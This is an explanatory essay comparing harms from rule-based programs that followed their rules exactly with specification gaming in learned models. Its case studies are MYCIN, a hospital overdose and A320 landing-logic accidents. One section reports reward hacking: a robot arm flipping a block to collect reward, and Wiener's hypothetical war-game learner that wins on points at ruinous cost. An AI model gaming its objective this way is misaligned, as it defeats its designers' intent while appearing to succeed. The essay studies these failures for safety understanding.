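# Harm from rule-based programs that followed their rules exactly, and how it compares with specification gaming in learned models

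## What counts as a literal-instruction failure

A literal-instruction failure is harm that occurs when a program correctly follows its written rules but produces a result that the people who wrote them would not have wanted. It can happen without a hardware fault or a typing error in the code. Investigators, courts and engineers have documented such failures in hospitals, aircraft, spacecraft, protective shutdown systems, stock trading and the payment of state benefits.

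The programs in these cases are rule-based, which means people wrote both the conditions they check and the actions they carry out. Most of today's prominent AI systems are learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward. A well-known failure in learned models is specification gaming, in which a model meets its objective as specified but not the purpose behind it. This resembles the failures of rule-based programs, though it is less clear how much the two have in common.

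### A sprinkler with one rule

Suppose a homeowner gives her garden sprinkler controller one rule: if the soil sensor reads below 20 per cent moisture at six in the morning, open the valve for thirty minutes. This is control logic, meaning hand-written conditions that determine when a machine or service may act, must act or must stop. An expert system is a more elaborate rule-based program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and draws conclusions from them.

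The sprinkler rule is also a specification, the written statement of what the program must do. The homeowner's intent is broader and mostly unwritten. She wants living plants and an affordable water bill. She also wants the pavement outside her gate to stay free of ice, although she has never had a reason to think about it.

One November morning, the soil moisture sensor reads 17 per cent and the air is two degrees below freezing. The sprinklers run for half an hour, the spray drifts over the pavement and freezes, and the postman slips and breaks his wrist. The sensor reading is accurate and below the threshold, so the program opens the valve for exactly as long as its rule specifies.

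### The test for including a case

A case counts if it meets three conditions: the program executed its rules correctly on the inputs it received, harm followed from that, and the authors of the rules would not have wanted the result. The postman's wrist qualifies. Several nearby accidents do not:

- If the installer meant to write "below 20" and wrote "above 20", the controller waters soaked ground. That is a coding error, because the program departs from what its author set out to write.
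- If the valve jams open, the lawn floods although the program sent the command to close. The hardware did the harm.
- If a neighbour's teenager gets hold of the password and floods the lawn for fun, that is misuse. Somebody wanted the damage.

Harm from a broken sensor meets the test, even though the fault is in the hardware, because the test includes the words "on the inputs it received". Harm from a jammed valve does not, because the program made the right decision and the machinery failed to carry it out. When a sensor gives a false reading, the machinery carries out a harmful decision that follows from a rule to act on one reading without checking it. That reliance on a single reading is part of the specification, even if nobody remembers choosing it.

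The third condition is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what people would have wanted in a situation they may never have considered. What they wrote about the rule's purpose before the accident is good evidence. A hasty change to the rule afterwards is weaker evidence, because organisations also change rules out of embarrassment or on a lawyer's advice. The condition does exclude important cases, such as a landlord who programs the heating to shut off when the rent is late. The program may do a good deal of harm by following its rules correctly, but it does what he wanted.

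### Why an engineer might just call it a bug

Many engineers would say that the sprinkler had a bug because it needed a frost rule and lacked one. The definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work on computer dependability by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, support this view. The paper defines a system's function as "what the system is intended to do" and the specification as a description of that function, which may be a bad one. A system fails when it stops delivering its function, either because it doesn't comply with the specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function".

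Avižienis and colleagues define a "fault" as the judged or supposed cause of the error that led to a failure. By that definition, the missing frost condition is a fault. It was dormant all summer and became active on the first freezing morning when the soil was dry.

A literal-instruction failure can be a bug in the broad sense, but the test picks out only bugs that comparing the program with its specification won't reveal. The sprinkler passes that comparison every time because it follows its one rule. To find the failure, someone has to consider how the rule will affect the postman in November.

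The border is still blurred, because a program can follow one specification while violating another. If the controller's manual had promised a frost cut-off and the programmer forgot to include it, the ice and the broken wrist would be the same, but the program would have broken a written requirement and the case would count as a coding error. The classification depends on what somebody wrote down or meant to write down, which an outsider often cannot find out. A manufacturer may also prefer to report that its software performed as designed, while a customer who wants a refund will call the same behaviour defective. In a borderline case, it is sensible to ask which document the program complied with and which document nobody wrote.

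### Four types

The documented cases differ in where the rule and the world part company, and four types cover most of them.

The frosty morning is an example of a true input in an unforeseen situation. The soil was dry, but the person who wrote the rule had pictured dry soil in summer, and her condition also matched dry soil in a frost.

In the next case, the program treats a false input as true. A dog digs up the sensor and leaves it on the patio, where it reads close to zero every morning. The controller follows its rule for that reading and waters an already waterlogged lawn every day until the cellar floods.

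Rules that are reasonable on their own can also cause harm when they interact. Say the homeowner adds a rule that puts a dose of fertiliser into every third watering. At one watering a day, that is a little over two doses a week. Her son later adds a rule that runs the sprinklers four times a day whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees. In a hot week the garden gets 28 waterings and nine doses of fertiliser, and the plants burn. Neither rule calls for nine doses a week, and a person who checks the rules one at a time will find nothing wrong with either.

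The last type is a rule that its author knows is wrong for some class of cases. The homeowner knows that the lavender by the fence will rot in wet soil, but she sets one threshold for the whole garden because separate zones cost more. This type is the hardest to fit to the third condition of the test, since an author who knew about the exception bears some responsibility for the harm. The case still qualifies if the harm defeats the purpose of the rule, which here was to keep the plants alive, but it would not qualify if she had decided that the lavender could die.

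Some accidents fit more than one type. A false reading can trigger two rules that work against each other, and investigators may disagree about whether the false reading or the conflict between the rules mattered more.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, warned about literal-instruction failures in 1949, when very few programs existed. In a draft article for *The New York Times*, he wrote that machines will do what we ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic talisman to wish for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The *Times* did not print the article at the time, but a scholar found the draft in MIT's archives in 2012, and *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) included excerpts.

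In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), Wiener compared decision machines that cannot learn to the monkey's paw. The revised text calls them "completely literal-minded", and he advised examining the laws of their action before letting them decide anything about our conduct. He compared machines that learn to the djinnee in the bottle, a spirit with a will of its own. He warned that they would be under no obligation to decide as we would have decided, or in ways we could accept. For example, if a chess machine can learn and its designers do not build in the rules of chess as fixed constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does some other task. Wiener also thought that bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs could be monkey's paws.

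By 1960 Wiener was also worried about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argued that poor results are to be expected when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose that has been incompletely communicated. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, because it acts too fast or because they lack the information, the outcome depends entirely on the purpose they gave it at the start. They therefore need to be sure that this purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

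In the same article he considered a learning machine that trains on war games. If the game's rules for victory do not match what the country wants, he expected the machine to find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. This is close to what researchers now call specification gaming, and the machine has no rule requiring it to sacrifice the country.

Wiener later blurred, or perhaps abandoned, the division between the paw and the djinnee. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, whose preface dates from 1963, he observed that magic grants what you ask for, not what you intend, and he expected automation, particularly with devices that learn, to be "similarly literal-minded". He also doubted that fail-safe design would help much. It works against dangers that people already understand, such as a pump that might burst, but does very little against unrecognised ones, such as the missing frost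 rule.

Wiener supported this warning with folk tales, games and imagined factories. These examples make his reasoning clear, but they cannot show how often such failures happen or whether learning machines and fixed-rule machines fail in the same way. His view on the second question seems to have changed over time.

### From wishes to models of the world

Engineers who study how people work with automation took up Norbert Wiener's phrase. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) drew on observational studies of workplaces that had adopted new technology. He summarized part of what he found in a principle he named "Norbert's Contrast", which holds that artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in how things turn out. Woods meant that these are the tendencies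 each starts with and returns to without continued effort, not that computers are stupid and people wise.

Safety researchers have since defined a literal-minded machine more precisely as a system that cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the actual world. Its actions suit the model, but they can do damage if the world is different, as when flight software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

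This definition is narrower than Wiener's idea. His bottle factory could have a perfect model of the world and still ruin its owner, because the owner's instruction was wrong. The later definition fits the dug-up soil sensor very well but the lavender rather badly, since the homeowner knew about the lavender. The frosty morning fits either, since one can say that the controller had no model of frost or that its owner asked for the wrong thing. Both ideas are needed to cover the four types.

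### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term for learned models: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". People also call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

Their first technical example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The designers based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of learning the difficult task of stacking, the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face.

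Krakovna and colleagues, who had gathered around 60 such examples by then, blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can even make the problem worse, because it may find an odd solution that a weaker one would have missed. They define the specification to include the reward, the training environment and the designers' assumptions about that environment, many of which "simply never occurred to the designer". One simulated robot was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designers had wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that there is no objective way to separate a bad surprise of this kind from a good one, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. As with the sprinkler, telling them apart requires knowing what the designers wanted.

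Read strictly, the 2020 definition also covers the sprinkler, because the controller satisfied its literal specification without achieving the outcome its owner intended. The everyday examples given with the definition include both kinds of failure. King Midas gets exactly the golden touch he asked for, as in a monkey's-paw story, while the student who copies a classmate's homework has looked for a loophole. The robot arm's behavior came from search, a process that generates many candidate actions and keeps the ones that score best, and nobody wrote a rule about flipping blocks. The sprinkler did no search, and the homeowner could have predicted the ice by reading her one rule. People disagree about whether this difference makes the two cases separate kinds of failure.

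Do programs that caused harm by following hand-written rules fail in the same way as learned models that game their objectives? If so, how much of what engineers, courts and investigators learned from those programs applies to models whose behaviour nobody wrote down?

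## Tests of expert systems, and one hospital overdose

Anyone can trace an expert system's conclusion back to the rules behind it. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial blood infections. Doctors never used it in routine care, so the evidence about its failures comes from tests and from awkward cases that critics thought up. The ordering software behind a 2013 overdose that nearly killed a boy at a San Francisco children's hospital was much simpler than MYCIN.

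### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. One of them, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is roughly that if an organism is Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it belongs to a group called bacteroides. Gram-negative bacteria are one of two broad classes identified by a dye test.

MYCIN works backwards from its goal, which engineers call backward chaining. To identify an organism, it tries every rule that draws a conclusion about identity. The bacteroides rule needs the result of the dye test. If MYCIN doesn't have that result, getting it becomes a smaller goal, and the program looks for rules that would supply it. If no rule does, it asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know, MYCIN drops the bacteroides rule and tries the others. In van Melle's sample consultation, the doctor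 answers about fifty questions before MYCIN gives a diagnosis.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Facts have certainty factors too. Suppose the laboratory is sure about the dye test and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6, which gives 0.48 for bacteroides. If another rule, using different evidence, supports bacteroides at 0.4, MYCIN adds 40 per cent of the gap between 0.48 and 1, so the total becomes 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. Any two positive factors x and y combine to x + y(1 − x). The result can't exceed 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect it.

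MYCIN's developers also set a threshold of 0.2, below which the program treats a condition as not true enough to pursue. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, so on their own they leave streptococcus off the list of causes to consider. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, the developers say they added the threshold to spare doctors pointless questions, and they call its value arbitrary. Some rule writers later chose their certainty factors with the threshold in mind.

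To set the factors, MYCIN's developers asked medical experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew the premises. The developers acknowledged that the answers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it, so a factor for streptococcus also reflected the danger of leaving streptococcus untreated. Separating probability from importance would have required more numbers than the experts could supply. MYCIN's rules therefore captured some of the doctors' intent, but only for dangers the doctors had in mind when they wrote the rules.

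MYCIN also searched, in a limited sense. It had a list of 120 organisms and gathered evidence for and against them. If six organisms are worth treating in a case, there are more than a billion possible sets of six, but MYCIN never generated and scored those sets. Unlike the robot arm that earned its reward by flipping a block, it could only return organisms its authors had listed, for reasons they had written down.

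### Cholera, a rusty car and a bird cage

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had been arguing since 1958 that programs need common sense. His lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) contains his best-known complaint about MYCIN. If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. Cholera kills through dehydration, so the urgent treatment is to replace the lost fluid.

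McCarthy traced the problem to what MYCIN could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Even patients were only partly represented, since the program asked about the current patient but never compared two. MYCIN could not have had a rule for warning that this patient would die within two weeks, because it had no way to represent a patient dying.

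Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a doctor who entered the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but it at least sent the doctor elsewhere. The cholera case is more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the name and produced a tidy prescription. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described the same weakness across systems of MYCIN's type, whose written knowledge often leaves out its own limits. McCarthy called such programs "brittle".

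The cholera case meets all but one of the conditions for a literal-instruction failure. MYCIN followed its rules and produced a result its developers would not have wanted, but no patient took the tetracycline. McCarthy also picked the example to make his point, and he gave no transcript of the session. The case is good evidence that correct rules could yield a deadly recommendation, but it doesn't show how often this would happen on a hospital ward.

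McCarthy conceded that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to do it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. When he asked experts whether someone could sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers, some said yes, provided somebody kept it up to date with new drugs and diagnoses. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it could not identify its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second group had picked up the programmer's habit of thinking that users are idiots.

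The question came up again in the discussion after the lecture, which appears in *Common Sense Reasoning*. An audience member proposed that the patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too.

Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, gave the example of a skin disease diagnosis program that is given a description of a rusty car and concludes that the car has measles. The story usually circulates without the program's name or a record of the session, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as a test result. It makes a slightly different point from McCarthy's example of the cholera patient, because it shows that every rule about spots could be medically sound without any of them checking that the spots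 were on a person.

Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that programs could use. A single general fact, such as that cars don't catch diseases, would block many absurd diagnoses that nobody had thought to list. But somebody still has to think of each piece of knowledge to add.

McCarthy doubted that anyone could list every condition on a rule in advance, a difficulty he called the qualification problem, so he hoped for a logic of defaults and exceptions. In his example, a customer hires someone to build a bird cage and gets one without a top. A judge will let the customer refuse to pay, because nobody needs to mention that birds fly. If the builder does put a top on and the customer objects that his bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said so. People rely on conventions like this whenever they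 give instructions. Someone writing a MYCIN rule could not rely on them, because the program would not supply a condition that the rule left out.

### The test against doctors

Giving a program ordinary cases and comparing its answers with those of people who do the job is a fairer test than using critics' examples. Yu, Fagan and colleagues did this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, using cases of acute infectious meningitis. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the cause.

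*Case Study*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, summarizes the design of a test that compared MYCIN's recommendations for ten cases with those of five members of Stanford's medical faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a student. Eight outside judges rated the recommendations without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN scored 65. The faculty members scored between 40 and 60, the fellow 60, the resident 45 and the student 30.

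The slides present these scores as points out of 80, one for each judge on each case. The scores are more likely percentages, which would put MYCIN at 52 points. MYCIN came first either way, though the judges rejected its recommendations 15 times out of 80 if the scores are points, or 28 times if they are percentages. They rejected the faculty's recommendations more often.

McCarthy accepted results of this kind, writing that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than students, interns and practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. This doesn't conflict with the cholera example, because the evaluation used cases from the area the rules were written for. Similarly, a homeowner could test her sprinkler controller every day from May to September and find no faults, because she would never have tested it in frost.

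MYCIN's developers had intended to test the program on hospital wards, where some patients would eventually have had diseases it wasn't built to diagnose, but they never ran that trial. They stopped work on the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978, despite its good scores, because they had learned how difficult it was to bring such a program into clinical work.

This history partly explains why documented injuries from expert systems like MYCIN are hard to find. MYCIN printed advice, and a doctor had to read it, believe it and write the prescription before it could affect a patient. A program that only advises can still do harm if someone follows its advice, but an investigator may well record the harm as that person's mistake. Because MYCIN had hardly any opportunity to injure anyone, its lack of injuries is weak evidence that its rules were safe.

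The arrangement also depended on McCarthy's assumption that the physician supplies the common sense. The evaluation did not test that assumption, because the judges rated prescriptions on paper. A 2013 overdose involving a hospital ordering system did test it, though unintentionally.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

A 16-year-old boy went into UCSF's Benioff Children's Hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disorder that causes repeated infections, and at home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. That evening the hospital gave him 38½ tablets in one dose.

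Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and described the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*, as well as in talks and interviews. Nearly everything written about the case relies on his account, so finding the same detail in several articles adds little evidence that it is correct. He worked at the hospital, which might have made him lenient, although he published a good deal that embarrassed it.

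The trouble started when a pharmacist told the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, according to Salber's book review, *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. She typed 160, which the ordering software, made by Epic, could treat as total milligrams or as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The hospital's version kept the unit from the last entry, and the original order was in milligrams per kilogram. The software also did little to draw attention to weight-based dosing, according to Zablocki (2016), in *Understand How Digital Medicine Is Changing Health Care*.

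*Septra PI*, the drug's prescribing information, lists 160 milligrams of trimethoprim, one of two active ingredients, in each double-strength tablet. A dose of 160 milligrams per kilogram is therefore one tablet per kilogram of body weight. The order for 38½ tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms. That many tablets contain 6,160 milligrams of trimethoprim and nearly 31 grams of the other ingredient, sulfamethoxazole.

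MYCIN guarded better against confusing a total dose with a dose per kilogram. In van Melle's sample consultation, the program recommends 119 milligrams of another antibiotic and prints the rate it used, 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, beside the dose. A doctor who sees both figures together is unlikely to mistake one for the other.

Wachter said on Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that the software alerted both the doctor and the pharmacist to a problem with the order, and both ignored the alerts. The pharmacist was sharing a space the size of a camper van with three colleagues, and alerts came up on almost every other prescription. The system could not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones, as Seegert (2015) reported in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, so the warning about a 39-fold overdose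 appeared among many minor ones. Clinicians can override more than 90 per cent of medication alerts, according to research cited in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

The approved order went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which had no rule limiting the number of tablets and packed them. Wachter thinks a pharmacy technician pouring the tablets out of a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

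The last person who could have stopped the dose was a young nurse working that night on a ward she didn't know. She thought the number of tablets looked strange. *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (The World, 2016) recounts that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy might be in a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and when she scanned the first tablet, the barcode scanner showed that the order was correct and that she had 38 more to scan. The boy didn't object, because his mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

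He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). About six hours after the dose, he had a seizure and stopped breathing. The emergency team revived him, and after days in intensive care he recovered without lasting effects.

### Whose mistake was it?

The nurse thought the scanner checked whether the dose was right, and Wachter admits that he hadn't understood what it did either until he analysed the case. At that stage the scanner only compares the tablets in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer. This is a sensible rule that catches a nurse who picks up the wrong packet, but it can't catch a wrong order, and in this case the scan reassured a worried nurse. The robot had the same limitation because it also worked from the order. The two alerts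 were the only automatic checks on the dose itself, and by then the staff had learned to click past alerts.

The overdose meets the test for a literal-instruction failure, though less clearly than the frozen pavement case. The software applied its unit rule to the entry, multiplied correctly and passed the result along, and nobody who configured it wanted a child to take 38½ tablets. The case is mostly like that of the dug-up soil sensor, in which a program treated a false input as true, but here the software supplied half of the false input itself. The resident typed the number, and the software set the unit by a rule that kept the previous setting and probably saved time on most orders.

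Human error contributed to this overdose. The resident missed the unit, two professionals dismissed a correct warning, and a nurse gave a dose she had doubts about. The software arguably did better than the people, because it flagged the problem twice, so the case can't be described as a machine missing an error that attentive people would have caught. But the people who set up the alerts also decided how often they would appear. If staff have to dismiss warnings all day to get any work done, then dismissing them is part of how the system runs, even if staff are supposed to read them.

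The case also weakens McCarthy's concession. He expected the physician to notice that tetracycline was not enough for cholera, and he may have been right about a doctor deciding alone whether to believe MYCIN. At UCSF the order went through a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and each had some reason to think that someone or something else had checked it. Wachter explains that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". If so, a program that is nearly always right makes people less likely to use the common sense that is supposed to catch its errors. One overdose can't establish this as a general rule, but it does show that an error can get past three trained people.

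According to a summary in *The downsides of automating health care*, by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015), the hospital's own analysis found many contributing factors, including an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, alert fatigue, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. UCSF fired nobody and changed both the software and its procedures. Wachter still believes that computers make hospital care safer on the whole. He also wants any nurse with a doubt to be able to halt an order without being made to feel foolish. That safeguard works only if there is time to stop and someone is in a position to do it.

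## Accident investigations of aircraft and spacecraft

Unlike the nurse in San Francisco, the pilots of Lufthansa flight 2904 had no time to stop and ask somebody. Their aircraft hit an earth bank beyond the end of the runway at Warsaw 34 seconds after touching down. For the first nine of those seconds, its control logic blocked the devices that should have slowed it down, and the cockpit had no switch to override that logic.

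Air accident investigators usually have better evidence about a program than Wachter had about the overdose. Flight recorders log speeds, lever positions and switch signals, often once a second or faster, and the manufacturer can supply the rules the computers were running. Investigators can then compare each condition in the rules with the input it received.

### Warsaw, September 1993

The Airbus A320 slows down on a runway mainly with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forwards.

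Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the A320's designers let them work fully only when sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. An accident in 1991 showed what they were guarding against, when a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and all 223 people on board died. In 1993, the A320's rules for a landing with full flaps were:

- **Ground spoilers** extend if the pilots have selected them and either both main landing gear shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots. It takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress one shock absorber.
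- **Thrust reversers** deploy if the pilots have selected them and both shock absorbers are compressed.
- **Wheel brakes** work once the wheels on both main gears are turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed, which the brake computer calculates.

Flight 2904 reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front was crossing the airport. The crew had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew faster than the normal approach speed of 130 knots, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They were still flying at 159 knots at 50 feet above the runway. The tower had reported a partial headwind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind of 15 to 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

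| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,112 | Reverser levers go to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left shock absorber compresses at 154 knots |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers are fully up |
| 13 | 1,830 | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
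| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits the earth bank |

The impact killed the training captain in the right-hand seat. A passenger who had lost consciousness died in the smoke. The other 68 people survived, 51 of them with serious injuries.

### Nine seconds without spoilers

The reversers stayed shut because the left wheels were in the air and only one of the two required shock absorbers had compressed. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that even with the wings level, the pilots would have waited about four seconds for the aircraft to slow down enough to compress both. He estimated that at 149 knots, the speed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, and compressing both shock absorbers takes at least 12.6.

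The spoilers could have removed that lift, but one of the two conditions for deploying them required most of the lift to be gone already. The other condition was wheel speed, which the designers could reasonably expect to rise as soon as the wheels touched the runway. But the left wheels were still off the ground, and the right wheels were aquaplaning, skimming over a film of water about three millimetres deep, so they never spun fast enough to meet the condition. The brakes also depended on wheel speed, so they stayed off.

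Leyman states the spoiler rule slightly differently from the official Polish report. In his version, one main wheel on the ground was enough if it was turning at 72 knots. The outcome is the same under either version because the wheels that touched the runway weren't turning fast enough.

Every sensor on flight 2904 gave the computers accurate readings. The designers had defined a landed aircraft by what is normal after touchdown, with weight on both landing gear legs and the wheels spinning, but flight 2904 was on the runway for nine seconds without meeting that definition.

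### How much of the accident was the logic?

The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after the windshear warning. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems, and that the operations manual had too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing. Many outside commentators mainly blamed the braking logic.

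Leyman tried to settle the matter by calculation. He had previously worked with Airbus but did this work independently, and he had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values. His model used a runway 2,830 metres long, and the simulated aircraft slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 metres, almost exactly where the real one did. He then changed one factor at a time.

| Single change | Distance needed to stop |
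|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 m |
| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
| Wet runway but no aquaplaning | 2,910 m |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

On these figures, the aircraft would have stopped with 85 metres to spare if the logic had been different or the airspeed lower. But the table holds everything else fixed, and the factors affected one another. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, more weight would have rested on the wheels, both shock absorbers would have compressed, and the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers, and the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,350 metres. Leyman remarked that one could use his figures to "justify almost any scenario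 that one wished".

He still criticised the rule. By his calculation it worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which left a barely adequate margin of three knots in a storm with gusts. Airbus's own manual allowed only 15, which would have left a tolerable margin of eight.

Höhl and Ladkin (1997) checked whether the official report's conclusions followed from its own facts. They listed the events and conditions it described, then applied a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Under this test, one event or condition is a causal factor of another if the second would not have occurred in the nearest possible world without the first. They joined the factors into a graph and found sixteen with no further causes in the graph, including the braking logic, the storm front and the crew's handling of the approach.

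The report's stated causes omitted two of the sixteen, the earth bank that the airport had built for radio equipment and the condition of the runway surface, although its text mentioned both. Höhl and Ladkin called the omission a mistake in reasoning. They noted that the Polish authorities controlled both and were also responsible for the report, but drew no further conclusion from that. Investigators who leave the bank off the list of causes are unlikely to recommend moving it. An aircraft leaving the runway at 72 knots might have come to rest with little damage if the ground ahead had been clear.

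This kind of analysis doesn't rank causes, since every factor that passes the test is equally necessary, but it does show that the software was one factor among many. A later chapter on the method, *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, breaks the accident into nineteen causal statements and labels design as a factor in two of them. The Warsaw accident still counts as a literal-instruction failure, because the rule doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm.

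### The repair

The investigators asked Airbus to consider letting pilots override the logic and use spoilers and reversers in an emergency, according to recommendations that Tree (2005), a contributor to a pilots' forum, quoted from the report. Airbus instead changed the rule by adding a function called phased lift dumping, which partly raises the spoilers earlier in the landing. This puts more weight on the wheels, which helps meet the conditions for the remaining braking functions.

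Airbus issued its first bulletin on the change in January 1995, according to CASA's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), an order from the Australian regulator. The French authority, the DGAC, made the change compulsory in August 1996, nearly three years after the crash. Its *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave operators twelve months to comply. The stated purpose was to reduce delays to automatic braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. Nobody involved seems to have argued that the aircraft should have kept its spoilers down at Warsaw.

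A new rule can also surprise people. In the forum thread *A320 Auto Brake activation*, an anonymous contributor worried that partial spoilers might trigger the automatic brakes while one main wheel was still in the air. The concern rests on that person's reading of a manual and may be wrong, but it is worth checking because the old rule made pilots wait for both wheels to touch down and the new one doesn't.

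### Copenhagen, April 2022

Nearly thirty years after Warsaw, another A320 crew had the opposite problem when a reverser opened and then would not close. According to the Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024), each engine has its own control computer, which opens the reverser's four doors into the airflow when both main shock absorbers are compressed and the pilot has pulled the thrust lever back into the reverse range. The computer closes the doors only when both shock absorbers are compressed and the lever is forward of that range.

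The designers had planned for bounces. If the lever moves forward while the computer is receiving a ground signal, the computer holds the command to close for eight seconds, or until all four doors have shut, even if the aircraft leaves the ground. But if the lever moves forward when there is no ground signal, the computer does not hold the command. It starts closing the doors when the signal returns and stops as soon as the signal is lost again.

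The flight had come from Lisbon with 102 passengers and seven crew, and it landed in gusty wind. At 10:05:24 the captain pulled both thrust levers to full reverse, and a second later both shock absorbers compressed. The aircraft bounced slightly. The captain didn't like its attitude and pushed both levers fully forward to take off again, at about the moment the left shock absorber extended. By 10:05:28 the right reverser had closed and its engine was about to accelerate. The left reverser stayed open. The left wheels touched the runway twice more, for about two seconds and then half a second, too briefly for the left reverser's doors to finish closing.

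With the right engine producing forward thrust and the left producing drag, the aircraft drifted left. It crossed the runway edge a few feet above the ground and nearly hit obstacles. A guide on the pilots' display that should have helped them correct the drift had also disappeared. The left engine's computer did hold that engine at idle, a safeguard that kept it from producing strong reverse thrust. The crew climbed away, shut down the left engine and landed on another runway 18 minutes later. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

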